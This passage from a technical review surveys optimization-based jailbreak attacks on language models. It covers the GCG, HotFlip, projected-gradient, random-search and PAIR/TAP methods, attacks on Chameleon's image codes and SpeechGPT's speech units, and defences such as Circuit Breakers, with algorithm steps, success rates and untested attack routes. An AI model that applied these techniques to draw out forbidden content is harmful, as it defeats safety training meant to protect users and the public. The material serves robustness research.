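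The estimate is rough. It counts only the tokens that the attacker adds, although every pass must also process the request and the target opening. If those total 40 tokens, text search has to process them 512 times per step, and the ratio rises to about seven. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the shortcut, and it uses the number of steps that sufficed with the shortcut in place. An attack that has to succeed through the real quantizer may need more steps.

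Image attacks still took less computation than text attacks after quantization, so quantization did not simply turn images into another kind of text. The encoder's smoothness still lets an attacker adjust all 1,024 positions at once. The quantizer did make some of the images in this experiment fail when delivered.

### No transfer to other models

The 30-billion-parameter Chameleon produced no unsafe answers with or without the images optimized on the smaller version, whichever shortcut the team had used. On LLaVA-1.6, a model with continuous image features, the images raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request in 80. The best text string raised it to 41.3%.

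This failure to transfer would matter a great deal to a company that keeps its weights secret, since an attacker could not prepare the image on an open model and then upload it. But quantization probably accounts for little of this protection, because Rando and colleagues cite concurrent work in which jailbreak images also failed to transfer between models with continuous features. The images made with the embedding shortcut are also a poor test of transfer, because they had already failed on the model they were made for once its quantizer was restored. Only the one-hot images still worked on their original model, so only they could show whether success transfers.

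The result doesn't help an open model either. If a company runs an unmodified copy of Chameleon on its servers, an attacker can download the same weights, use them to find an image that works, and submit it. The 47.5% applies to this setting. Someone who runs the model on their own machine doesn't need an image. The team got unsafe answers to 81.3% of requests by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal and subtracting it.

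### Circuit Breakers

The defence that did best on Chameleon was Circuit Breakers, a form of training that disrupts the language model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues applied a version trained only on text, then ran the attacks afresh against the protected model, again with the shortcuts in place for images.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | With Circuit Breakers |
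|---|---|---|
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient (text) | 63.8% | 10.0% |

Even when the attack bypassed the quantizer, almost no image worked. Single images optimized on several requests did somewhat better, with a success rate of at most 10.0%. The protection carried over from text to images, which is encouraging because it suggests that both kinds of attack depend on similar activity deeper in the model.

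Two things weaken the result. First, the protected model often produced gibberish, so some of the protection came from breaking the model's output, and a model that does this often would be of little use. The judges sometimes mistook the gibberish for a successful jailbreak, so the team discarded any answer with more than 15 special characters. Second, the attacks were only partly adaptive. They had access to the protected model's gradients, but they still optimized for a compliant opening instead of targeting the internal activity that Circuit Breakers responds to.

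A filter that looks for improbable input would not have helped against the jailbreak images. Because Chameleon also generates images, it can estimate how probable a sequence of image codes is, and the jailbreak images were slightly more probable than harmless ones. The jailbreak text strings, however, were less probable than normal text.

### Later attacks on models with image codes

Since then, Bhagwatkar et al. and Loughzali et al. have used straight-through gradients to attack other quantized models, though not to overcome refusals.

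Bhagwatkar and colleagues came closest to a jailbreak by forcing captions on UniTok-MLLM, the model that reads UniTok's codes. Besides the stock-market advice for a tennis photograph, they made it answer a picture of zebras with an insult and a picture of a pedestrian with a request to transfer money. The changes to the images stayed within 4/255, whereas the attacks on Chameleon had no such limit. When they swapped in an encoder retrained on attacked images, the model described all three pictures normally again. These are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

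A short search of the literature found no study that repeats the Chameleon experiment on another model, though one may exist. Candidates include Emu3.5 and AnyGPT, which the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes as adding codes to the text vocabulary in the same way as Chameleon. AnyGPT has 8,192 codes for images, 1,024 for speech and 8,192 for music. A one-hot shortcut should work on such models with little change, since it only needs a vocabulary to spread its probabilities over.

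Q-MLLM would be easier still. Its codes already lie in the language model's input space, so an attacker needs no trained network. The identity function is available, and if it gives poor directions, the attacker can compute a softmax over the distances to the codes,

$$p_k \propto e^{-\lVert h - e_k\rVert^2 / T},$$

use its derivative on the backward pass only, and try a range of temperatures. Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

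## How search over tokens jailbreaks text models

Text models have always taken discrete input, and for a while this seemed to protect them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that earlier researchers had failed to find reliable jailbreaks by automatic search. They attribute this to tokens, which give the attacker fewer dimensions than pixels do and seem to make the search computationally hard. Their own method succeeded by using an idea from 2017, that a gradient can predict which token swaps are worth trying even though it can't move one token gradually toward another.

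### Predicting the effect of a swap

The token at position $i$ can be represented as a one-hot vector $x_i$, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $x_i$ by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, and this multiplication is differentiable. The attacker can therefore compute how fast the objective $J$ would rise if the entry for another token grew, even though a fractional entry such as 0.3 doesn't correspond to any text.

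Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this to estimate the effect of a whole swap. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so

$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}} \;=\; (e_b - e_a)\cdot\frac{\partial J}{\partial e}\,,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and the last derivative is with respect to the embedding at position $i$. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every token at every position. Measuring the same swaps exactly takes a forward pass for each. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 65,000, as in the open model Falcon, that would be 1.3 million passes for a single step.

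The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from $e_a$ to $e_b$. This is reasonable for a pixel that moves by 1/255, but less so for a token, whose embedding must change in one large step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter. Changing an average of 4.18% of the characters was enough to make it misclassify a story. Against a classifier that reads whole words, they required each swap to preserve the sentence's meaning, and the attack succeeded on only 41 sentences, or 2%. A jailbreak string can be gibberish, which makes the search much easier.

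### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues call their method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It appends a string of 20 tokens to the request and improves it in steps:

1. Compute the gradient and shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. Build 512 candidate strings, each with one random position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate to measure $J$ exactly.
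4. Adopt the best candidate and start again, for up to 500 steps.

A toy example shows why the exact measurement matters. A model reads three tokens from a vocabulary of four: cat, dog, fish and bird, with the one-number embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 4. It adds the three numbers to get a sum $s$, and the attacker wants to maximize $J = -(s-5)^2$. The search has reached "bird cat cat", so $s = 4$ and $J = -1$. The slope of $J$ with respect to each embedding is $-2(s-5) = 2$. These are the possible swaps at the second position:

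| New token | Estimated change in $J$ | Real change in $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| dog | +2 | +1 |
| fish | +4 | 0 |
| bird | +8 | −8 |

The estimate reverses the correct order of the swaps because the larger jumps overshoot the peak at 5. An attacker who trusted it would move to "bird bird cat", where $s = 8$ and $J = -9$. The slope there is $-6$, so the swap ranked highest turns a bird back into a cat, and the search alternates between the two sums forever. An attacker who computes $J$ exactly for each candidate picks dog and reaches the maximum in one step.

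This works only if "dog" is on the shortlist. With a shortlist of two tokens per position, the search would have tested "fish" and "bird" and found no improvement, so the shortlist needs to be long when the estimate is noisy.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, each with about 7 billion parameters. They tested each method on 100 forbidden requests and on 100 harmful sentences that the model had to output word for word. The table gives attack success rates.

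| Method | Vicuna, requests | Vicuna, exact sentences | Llama-2, requests | Llama-2, exact sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 25% | 45% | 3% |
| GCG | 99% | 88% | 56% | 57% |

AutoPrompt is almost the same algorithm as GCG. Both use gradients to shortlist tokens and then measure 512 candidates per step. But AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. This change raised the success rate at making Llama-2 output exact target sentences from 3% to 57%. Testing with only the older methods would have made Llama-2 look far more robust than it was.

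### How informative the gradient is

The estimate is noisy on real models too. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They sampled candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, although the largest improvements did cluster near the top. The estimate also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

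The search also gets stuck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text to maximize a feature's activation, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known for that feature. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no better string exists.

Several later methods improve how GCG uses the gradient. GCG picks positions at random and ranks replacement tokens by $\partial J/\partial x_{i,b}$ alone, ignoring the formula's other term, which is for the token being removed. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that the best swaps usually removed a token whose own gradient showed it was hurting the attack. Restricting the search to those positions and changing several at once raised success on Llama-2 from 54% to 74% and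 made the attack up to 1.5 times as fast.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of large jumps. The dot product in the estimate increases with a swap's length as well as its alignment with the gradient. If the gradient is $(1, 0)$, a jump of $(3, 4)$ scores 3 and a jump of $(2, 0)$ scores only 2, although the longer jump points more than 50 degrees away from the gradient. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose direction fits best and only then considers the size of the jump. Combined with a new objective that penalizes refusals later in the answer, the method succeeded on all test requests on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, another open 7-billion-parameter model.

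### Blending tokens and rounding afterwards

An attacker can also search over blends of tokens. Each position gets a weight $w_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the blended embedding $\sum_k w_k e_k$, where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. Because the weights are continuous, the attacker can adjust them with ordinary gradient ascent, then round each position to its highest-weighted token to get text.

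Searching over blends of tokens tends to fail when the result is rounded to real tokens, because the attack may depend on a blend that no token produces. Chameleon's one-hot shortcut fails at high temperatures for the same reason. GBDA, one of the methods that did badly compared with GCG, searches over blends. PEZ rounds to real tokens at every step but applies the resulting gradient to continuous vectors, and it did little better.

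Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, made blending competitive by keeping the blends close to real tokens. After each gradient step they force the weights at every position to be non-negative and add up to 1, which sets most of them to exactly zero. They also limit how mixed a position may be, using the Gini index

$$1 - \sum_k w_k^2 .$$

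An even blend of two tokens scores 0.5, a blend of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18, and a single token scores 0. On one Falcon model, these constraints cut the options at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. After every step, the search also rounds the string, tests the rounded version on the real model and keeps the best one found so far.

With an average of 60 seconds per request on one GPU, this method succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It ran 28.2 steps per second against GCG's 0.3 because it doesn't have to test hundreds of candidates at each step. Processing 25 requests in parallel gave it some advantage in this comparison, and Vicuna is an easy target. Geisler and colleagues report that the search sometimes goes many steps without finding a better rounded string.

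An attacker who uses a chatbot submits text rather than token numbers, so rounding to tokens does not guarantee that the model receives the sequence the attacker optimized. Suppose the search settles on the pieces "unh" and "appy". Together they spell "unhappy", which the tokenizer may split into "un" and "happy" instead. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on the method of Geisler and colleagues, handles this by converting the rounded tokens to text and back. Implementations of GCG commonly discard candidates that change in this way. Attackers who submit text therefore also cannot use some token sequences, but they can avoid these with little effort.

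### Searching without gradients

Attackers who cannot see the weights can still score a candidate prompt if the model's provider reveals output probabilities. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) use only the probability that the answer begins with a word such as "Sure". They append 25 tokens to the request, change a few neighbouring tokens at random and keep the change if that probability rises. They allow up to 10,000 attempts and ten restarts. They then use a string that works for an easy request as the starting point for a harder one.

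Each request goes inside a handwritten template that tells the model how to begin its answer. The whole attack obtained forbidden answers to all 50 test requests from GPT-4o and all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 50 with the template alone, so these results do not measure random search by itself.

Providers can remove this kind of access. Two earlier attacks relied on an OpenAI setting that let users shift the reported probabilities, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed it. Anthropic's interface did not reveal probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run their search on Claude models. For most of these models, they instead used a feature that let users write the beginning of the model's answer.

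Beam search builds the string from left to right. One such method, BEAST, keeps a set of partial strings, extends each with tokens to which the target model assigns high probability, scores the results and keeps the best. It needs the model's next-token predictions but no gradient, and it is fast. In the feature experiments by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% of features, and the two tended to fail on different ones. A hybrid that starts with beam search and continues with gradient-guided swaps beat GCG on 70.4% of features.

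Evolutionary methods combine and mutate a population of prompts and keep the best ones. AutoDAN, one such method, produces readable prompts instead of gibberish.

Attackers who see only the text of the answers can have another language model write the prompts. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt and revises it in response to the target's replies until the target complies. TAP arranges the proposed prompts in a tree and saves queries by dropping unpromising branches before sending them to the target. The discreteness of the input hardly matters for these methods, because they never make small changes to a vector. But they can find only prompts that the attacking model would write. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 94% of requests to Vicuna but only 10% of requests to Llama-2, while TAP succeeded on 94% for Vicuna and 4% for Llama-2.

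### What discreteness costs the attacker

One way to measure how much protection tokens give is to attack a model without them. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added vectors to the model's input instead of tokens and adjusted them by gradient steps, without requiring them to match any entry in the embedding matrix. An attacker needs a copy of the weights to do this and can't do it through a chat window, but the attack shows how easy the search becomes when it isn't restricted to tokens.

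The attack needed an average of 9 steps to get a compliant opening, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. A rough count agrees fairly well. If a backward pass again counts as three forward passes, 9 steps take as much compute as 36 forward passes. A full GCG run takes as much as about 258,000 forward passes, nearly all of it to test candidates, or about 7,000 times as much. If GCG succeeds after 100 steps, as it typically did on Chameleon, the factor is about 1,400.

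The difference in success rates was much smaller. In one setting on Llama-2, Schwinn and colleagues judged only the answer from the first step that produced a compliant opening, and the embedding attack succeeded on 68.5% of requests. GCG's rate for single requests on that model was 56%. The embedding attack reached 100% when they sampled an answer at every step and counted a request as broken if any answer complied, which gives the attacker many more tries.

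Discrete input made the attack require thousands of times more computation, but the total was still modest. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reports that a complete GCG run of 500 steps against the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took about an hour on one workstation GPU. Token attacks remained practical because continuous attacks take only seconds. If continuous attacks had needed a day of computing time, a factor of several thousand would have put token attacks out of reach for most people.

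The comparison measures computation. It provides little evidence about which harmful inputs exist, because an embedding attack, like Chameleon's embedding shortcut, can rely on vectors far from any token.

### Comparing optimizers on equal terms

Published success rates for these methods are hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that each new optimizer comes with its own models, settings and additions, such as a different objective or prompt template, so it is unclear which part produced the improvement. For example, Li and colleagues report a 42% success rate for AutoDAN on Llama-2, while Xu and colleagues report 26%. Speed also depends on the implementation. Ben-Tov and Sharif's rewrite of GCG found strings of about the same quality as a popular existing implementation but ran about 2.5 times as fast, a bigger speedup than Li and colleagues got from changing the algorithm.

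TROPT is their shared software framework for such methods, released in June 2026. They used it to run 14 optimizers with the same objective, the same string length and the same limit on computation, roughly the cost of one original GCG run. The targets were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 3 12B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They ranked the optimizers by how probable each made the target opening, where rank 1 is best:

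| Optimizer | What it does | Average rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | GCG with different candidate sampling | about 3 |
| MAC | GCG that also uses gradients from earlier steps | about 3.5 |
| GCG | shortlists by gradient, then measures | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |
| HotFlip | follows the gradient estimate without measuring | last |

A difference in rank is statistically significant only above about 1.5, so PAL is better than GCG but MAC may not be. GBDA, PEZ and the beam-search methods ranked lower, though beam search stopped early and used less than a tenth of the computation. The ranking by probability closely matched the ranking by actual jailbreaks (a correlation of 0.90).

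RAL uses no gradient information, yet it did about as well as GCG for the same computation. It tests 32 random candidates at each step instead of the 512 that GCG selects, so it can take about 16 times as many steps. HotFlip, which uses the gradient but never checks its predictions, came last by a wide margin. For text, then, testing candidates matters more than having the gradient. A defence that only removed the gradient would slow the best attacks a little but leave the attacker with a method about as good as GCG. However, RAL needs the probability of every word in the target opening, which providers of closed models rarely reveal in full.

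The choice of optimizer also matters less than other parts of the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif took strings optimized for one request to Gemma 3 12B and tried them on 100 other requests. The median success rate rose by more than half when they replaced the usual target, "Sure, here is", with the opening of an answer from a version of the same model without its refusal training. Changing the objective function didn't consistently help. The handwritten template by Andriushchenko and colleagues had the largest effect. With a meaningless placeholder instead of an optimized string, the success rate was 72%, compared with 2% without the template. Optimizing the string for a single request added at most about 6 points.

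The optimizers are still improving, and much of the progress takes little effort. Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL and MAC in a few lines of code, and the combination got the best average rank so far, though its lead over either one is within the margin of error. They also cite 2026 work in which AI agents discover new attack algorithms automatically.

### Differences between models

Models of the same size vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on five open chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and placed the optimized string either after the request, as usual, or before it.

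| Model | String after the request | String before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 11% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 91% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 94% | 71% |

Since size is nearly constant here, the differences must come mostly from training or from how well GCG works on each model. For DeepSeek, the cause is probably how well GCG works. Strings optimized on Qwen obtained forbidden answers from DeepSeek for 27% or 28% of requests, depending on where the string was during optimization, while strings optimized on DeepSeek itself did so for 12% or 15%. (These figures count a success in either position.) The attacker with less access did better, which is the same anomaly that showed the attack on thermometer encoding was weak.

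Llama-2 shows a similar pattern. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 56% of requests when they optimized a separate string for each one. A single string optimized on 25 requests worked for 88% of those and for 84% of 100 new ones. The separate searches must therefore have missed strings that would have worked on many of the requests where they failed. Llama-2's safety training did make the search harder, as its scores under every early method show, but newer attacks such as TAO-Attack reach 100%.

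There is less evidence on whether larger models resist these attacks better. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each model and reached a 100% success rate on the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The best earlier results were 92%, 30% and 38%, but the lower figures for the larger models come partly from different sets of requests and different judges. Within this family, at least, having ten times as many parameters did not lower the success rate of the adapted attacks.

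Training on attacked text can help more. Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their news classifier on text altered by HotFlip, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training on noisy embeddings, a continuous substitute for changing the text itself, lowered it only to 87.4%. They warn that the attack they used in training was weaker than the one they used in testing.

Strings optimized on open models have become a less reliable way to attack closed ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 46.9% of requests when they tried several strings on each. In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, GCG strings succeeded on 4% to 10% of requests to GPT-4 and at most 3% to GPT-4o and Claude 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on GPT-4o the same year by searching on it directly, so the low rates don't measure how robust those models were.

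## Token search in visual and audio codebooks

A language model that reads images or speech as codes looks up a vector for each code, just as it does for each text token. Search methods developed for text therefore need little change to run on codes. Delivering the result is harder for images than for text, because an attacker can't type image codes and must produce a picture that the image tokenizer turns into them.

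### Which text methods carry over

The closest tests of token search used speech. SpeechGPT is an open model that cuts speech into short frames, assigns each frame to one of about 1,000 sound units and adds those units to its text vocabulary. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) searched for harmful sequences of these units by trial and comparison. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) optimized a sequence of units and then looked for a sound that produces it. For images, the closest test is Rando and colleagues' attack on Chameleon, which searched over blends of codes.

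| Method | What the attacker needs | Tests on a codebook | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot gradient ranking | The language model's weights | None on image codes; unclear for speech | The gradient should rank codes as it ranks words, since both go through a lookup table |
| Random swaps | The probability of a target answer | 89% success on speech units | The same search should run on image codes, at a higher cost per candidate |
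| Evolutionary search | A score for each candidate | None | Mixing two code sequences may give one that no image produces |
| Continuous relaxation | The weights of the image tokenizer and the language model | 47.5% success on Chameleon's image codes | Other models that read image codes should be vulnerable too |

The entry for gradient ranking on speech is unclear because Kang and colleagues do not say how they searched for units. Ranking, swapping and evolving all produce a list of codes, so the attacker must still find an image or sound that matches it. Rando and colleagues avoided that problem by optimizing pixels throughout.

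Ranking or swapping image codes takes a lot of computation. One step of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) tests 512 candidates, and on Chameleon each test would process 1,024 image codes instead of a 20-token string. By the counting rule that Rando and colleagues use, that is about 130 times the computation of one step of their pixel attack. An attacker who has the weights therefore has little reason to search over codes unless the substitute gradient fails. Testing fewer candidates would reduce the computation, and on text, 32 random swaps per step matched GCG for the same amount of computation.

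Very large codebooks look like another obstacle, because the ranking has to score every code. *UniWeTok* (2026) describes an image tokenizer with $2^{128}$ codes, far too many to list. But each code in a binary codebook like this one is a string of bits, so an attacker could rank bit flips instead. If each bit $b_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the model reads the bits as a vector, flipping one bit changes it by $-2b_j$, and the objective changes by about

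$$\Delta J \approx -2\,b_j\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_j}.$$

The structure of binary codes implies that one backward pass would give all 128 estimates at every position, but this has not been tested as an attack.

Evolutionary search also needs a way to combine two candidates. Joining halves of two text prompts makes another prompt that can be typed, but joining halves of two image code sequences may make a sequence that no image encodes to. Kang and colleagues gave SpeechGPT spoken versions of prompts that AutoDAN, an evolutionary method, had generated for a text model. At most 0.4% succeeded, but this did not test evolutionary search over speech units.

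### Counting the code sequences

Zhao and colleagues expect random search to struggle against Q-MLLM partly because the attacker has only 16,000 codes to work with. But an image uses 576 of them, one per patch, in any combination. With $N$ codes at each of $T$ positions there are $N^T$ sequences, and it takes $T\log_2 N$ bits to specify one:

$$576 \times \log_2 16{,}000 \approx 8{,}040 \text{ bits}, \qquad 20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 300 \text{ bits}.$$

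The figure on the right is for a 20-token text suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's. In theory, a Q-MLLM image therefore gives the attacker about 27 times as many bits as the suffix that GCG usually optimizes.

Both numbers are upper bounds, and the one for images is probably much looser. Some codes may never occur. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, found that the image generator Taming uses only 971 of its 16,384 codes, which reduces each position from 14 bits to about 10. Other codes are nearly interchangeable, so many different sequences represent nearly the same picture. Some sequences may also combine common codes in ways the encoder never produces. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of Q-MLLM's codes are in use, but even if only a tenth were, the bound would still be about 6,100 bits.

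A large number of possible sequences doesn't prove that any of them is a jailbreak, because that depends on how the language model responds to the codes. A model that ignored its images, for example, would refuse a forbidden request under all $2^{8040}$ sequences. The few FigStep images that got past Q-MLLM are better evidence because they show that harmful sequences exist for at least some requests.

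The number of possible sequences is also a poor measure of how hard the search is, because an attacker doesn't have to try them all. A greedy search changes one position at a time. There are about 9.2 million possible single swaps in Q-MLLM and 640,000 in the text suffix, a ratio of about 14. In both cases, the search samples a few hundred of them at each step.

### Producing an image for chosen codes

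A small example shows how a sequence can be out of reach. Suppose a picture has two patches with brightness $p_1$ and $p_2$ between 0 and 1, and the encoder mixes them:

$$h_1 = 0.6\,p_1 + 0.4\,p_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.4\,p_1 + 0.6\,p_2 .$$

With codes at 0, 0.5 and 1, there are nine two-code sequences. But $h_1 - h_2 = 0.2\,(p_1 - p_2)$, so the two outputs never differ by more than 0.2. Putting code 0 next to code 1, in either order, requires one output below 0.25 and the other above 0.75. No picture can produce those two sequences, although each of the three codes is easy to get. Real encoders mix information among many more patches.

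Attackers cannot deliver some text tokens to a model through speech. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesizer to read five kinds of text jailbreak aloud. The average success rate was 42.7% on text models and 9.1% on models that process speech directly. GCG strings failed partly because they rely on symbols such as punctuation, which a synthesizer doesn't pronounce. This explains only some of the drop, since handwritten jailbreaks also did badly. They attribute that to recordings too long for the models to handle.

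Many image tokenizers have a decoder that turns codes back into a picture. An attacker could decode the chosen codes and upload the resulting picture, but this works only if the tokenizer assigns the same codes when it encodes the picture again.

Researchers studying watermarks have measured how often that happens. These watermarks are hidden patterns in the codes a generator outputs, and a detector can find the pattern only if it recovers those codes from the finished image. Jovanović and colleagues generated images, text and speech, converted them back to tokens and counted the positions that kept the same token. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, made the same measurement on Infinity, an image generator with between $2^{32}$ and $2^{64}$ codes.

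| Material | Positions that keep their token |
|---|---|
| Text from Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% |
| Images from Taming | 66% |
| Taming images after strong JPEG compression | 31% |
| Taming images after a horizontal flip or a crop | 1% |
| Speech from Moshi | 36% |
| Images from Infinity | 2.4% |

Text tokens survive decoding and re-encoding almost perfectly, but a third of Taming's image codes change even when the picture is unedited. Jovanović and colleagues say this happens because developers train image tokenizers to reproduce a picture from its codes, not to recover codes from a picture, and because the training data contains no decoded images. The codes are also tied to positions, so flipping or cropping the picture changes nearly all of them.

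Infinity's 2.4% understates how stable its images are. Each code is a string of 32 to 64 bits and counts as changed if any bit differs, but 77.4% of the individual bits stay the same. Chance would give 50%, so the bits preserve a good deal of the original but far from all of it.

None of these figures comes from an attack, and an attacker could do better or worse. The codes in these experiments came from generators trained to produce plausible pictures. A sequence found by adversarial search may be much less plausible, and the decoder may handle it badly. But nobody adjusted these pictures to hit particular codes, and an attacker with the encoder's weights can change the pixels until more of the codes match the intended ones.

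Jovanović and colleagues raised the match for Taming to more than 80% by retraining the decoder together with a copy of the encoder. That helps the owner of a watermark, who can read images with the new encoder. An attacker could also retrain the decoder, but the target model would still use the original encoder.

It is also unclear how many codes have to match. Taming's images have 256 positions, and if each matched independently with a probability of 66%, all of them would match with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. An attack that needed every code would almost never work by decoding alone. But many code changes are harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that even attacks that failed to mislead a model had changed most of the image's codes. Optimized jailbreaks may be more fragile than ordinary image content, but none of these studies measured that.

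### Greedy search over speech units

Ma and colleagues carried out the whole process on SpeechGPT, from the search over units to a sound file. They assume access to the component that turns sound into units and to a vocoder, a network that turns units into sound. From the language model itself they used only the loss for a chosen answer, which measures how improbable the model finds it. They call the setting white-box, but the search uses no gradients or weights from the language model. It has four steps:

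1. Convert the spoken forbidden question into units and append a string of random ones. The team used 200 when it counted iterations.
2. At each added position, try several random replacements and keep the one with the lowest loss.
3. Repeat until the model complies.
4. Turn the sequence into sound with the vocoder, then adjust added noise until the sound gives the chosen units again.

Specifying a string of 200 units from a set of about 1,000 takes roughly 2,000 bits, so the size of this search space is between that of a short text suffix and that of a Q-MLLM image. The search took 363 iterations on average, but Ma and colleagues don't define an iteration or say how many replacements they tried at each position.

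They tested the attack on 60 questions, ten in each of six forbidden categories, and judged most of the answers by hand.

| Input to SpeechGPT | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Spoken question alone | 23% |
| Plot, a handwritten fictional scenario | 30% |
| Voice Jailbreak, another handwritten scenario | 75% |
| Searched units with no spoken question | 83% |
| Spoken question followed by searched units | 89% |

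(The text of the paper gives 30% for the spoken question alone, but the six categories in its table average 23%.)

The search clearly works, but SpeechGPT was not a hard target. A handwritten story with no optimization succeeded 75% of the time, on about eight fewer questions than the full attack. One category has a success rate of 95%, which is impossible with ten questions run once each, so some of the figures must combine several runs.

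The 83% result is surprising because the audio contained no spoken question. The search started from random units and optimized all of them toward an affirmative answer. Presumably the target answer named the subject, and the model continued from it. This version also needed fewer iterations, 262 on average.

The success rate matters to an attacker only if it was measured on audio that SpeechGPT had to convert back into units. It almost certainly was. Ma and colleagues describe converting the units to audio and running the model again, and they report that success rises with the amount of noise they allow in step 4, exceeding 93% at the highest limit they mention. The noise limit affects only the audio, so it would not have changed the success rate if they had fed the units directly to the model.

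Ma and colleagues do not report what share of the units stayed the same after the conversion. They give only a reconstruction loss, which drops sharply once the noise limit passes 0.04. The attack still worked after the audio was tokenized, but the study doesn't show whether it needed a nearly exact match or would have worked with many wrong units. They also note that the noise often had to cover the whole recording, which made it sound worse. Chen, Song and colleagues caution that the method is specific to SpeechGPT and may not work on other models.

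### Fitting a sound to the units

Kang and colleagues also attacked SpeechGPT in two stages, and they explain the second stage in more detail. Once they have a target unit $k_i$ for each frame, they adjust the sound to minimize

$$\sum_i \max\Bigl(\lVert h_i - e_{k_i}\rVert^2 - \min_{j \ne k_i}\lVert h_i - e_j\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\Bigr),$$

where $h_i$ is the encoder's output for frame $i$ and $e_j$ is the vector for unit $j$. A frame adds nothing to the sum once its target is closer than every other unit by the margin $\alpha$. (The paper prints a maximum where this formula has the minimum. That would compare the target with the most distant unit instead of its nearest rival, so it is probably a misprint.)

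The formula needs gradients only from the encoder and does not involve the quantizer or the language model, so the missing derivative at the rounding step is not a problem. Kang and colleagues also tried minimizing the squared distance to the target vectors, but found that the margin version worked much better. This is probably because minimizing squared distance keeps moving each output toward the exact centre of its cell, even though any point in the cell gives the right unit.

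The attack added a short sound after each spoken request and tried to make that sound resemble ordinary noise, such as a car horn, a restriction that someone attacking their own chatbot would not need. On 520 forbidden requests, it succeeded against SpeechGPT 60% or 64% of the time, depending on how success was judged. The spoken requests alone succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, and GCG strings read aloud succeeded 17% to 18% of the time. The headline average of 75% over three open models is less relevant here because the other two, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni, take continuous features as input and have no codebook.

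Like Ma and colleagues, the team does not report how many of the chosen units the final audio reproduced. Still, two groups have delivered harmful unit sequences through a speech tokenizer that blocks ordinary gradients.

### The missing test on images

No paper found for this report uses greedy, random or evolutionary search over an image codebook to jailbreak a model. Rando et al. ran GCG on Chameleon's text tokens but not on its image codes. Loughzali et al. and Bhagwatkar et al. attacked image encoders without searching for particular codes.

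An image attack could use the same two stages as the speech attack. The attacker would search for 576 codes that make Q-MLLM comply, then adjust the pixels until the encoder produced those codes. However, there may be no image that produces them. Pushing an image toward the features of another picture is a similar task, but it is known to have a solution because the other picture has exactly those features.

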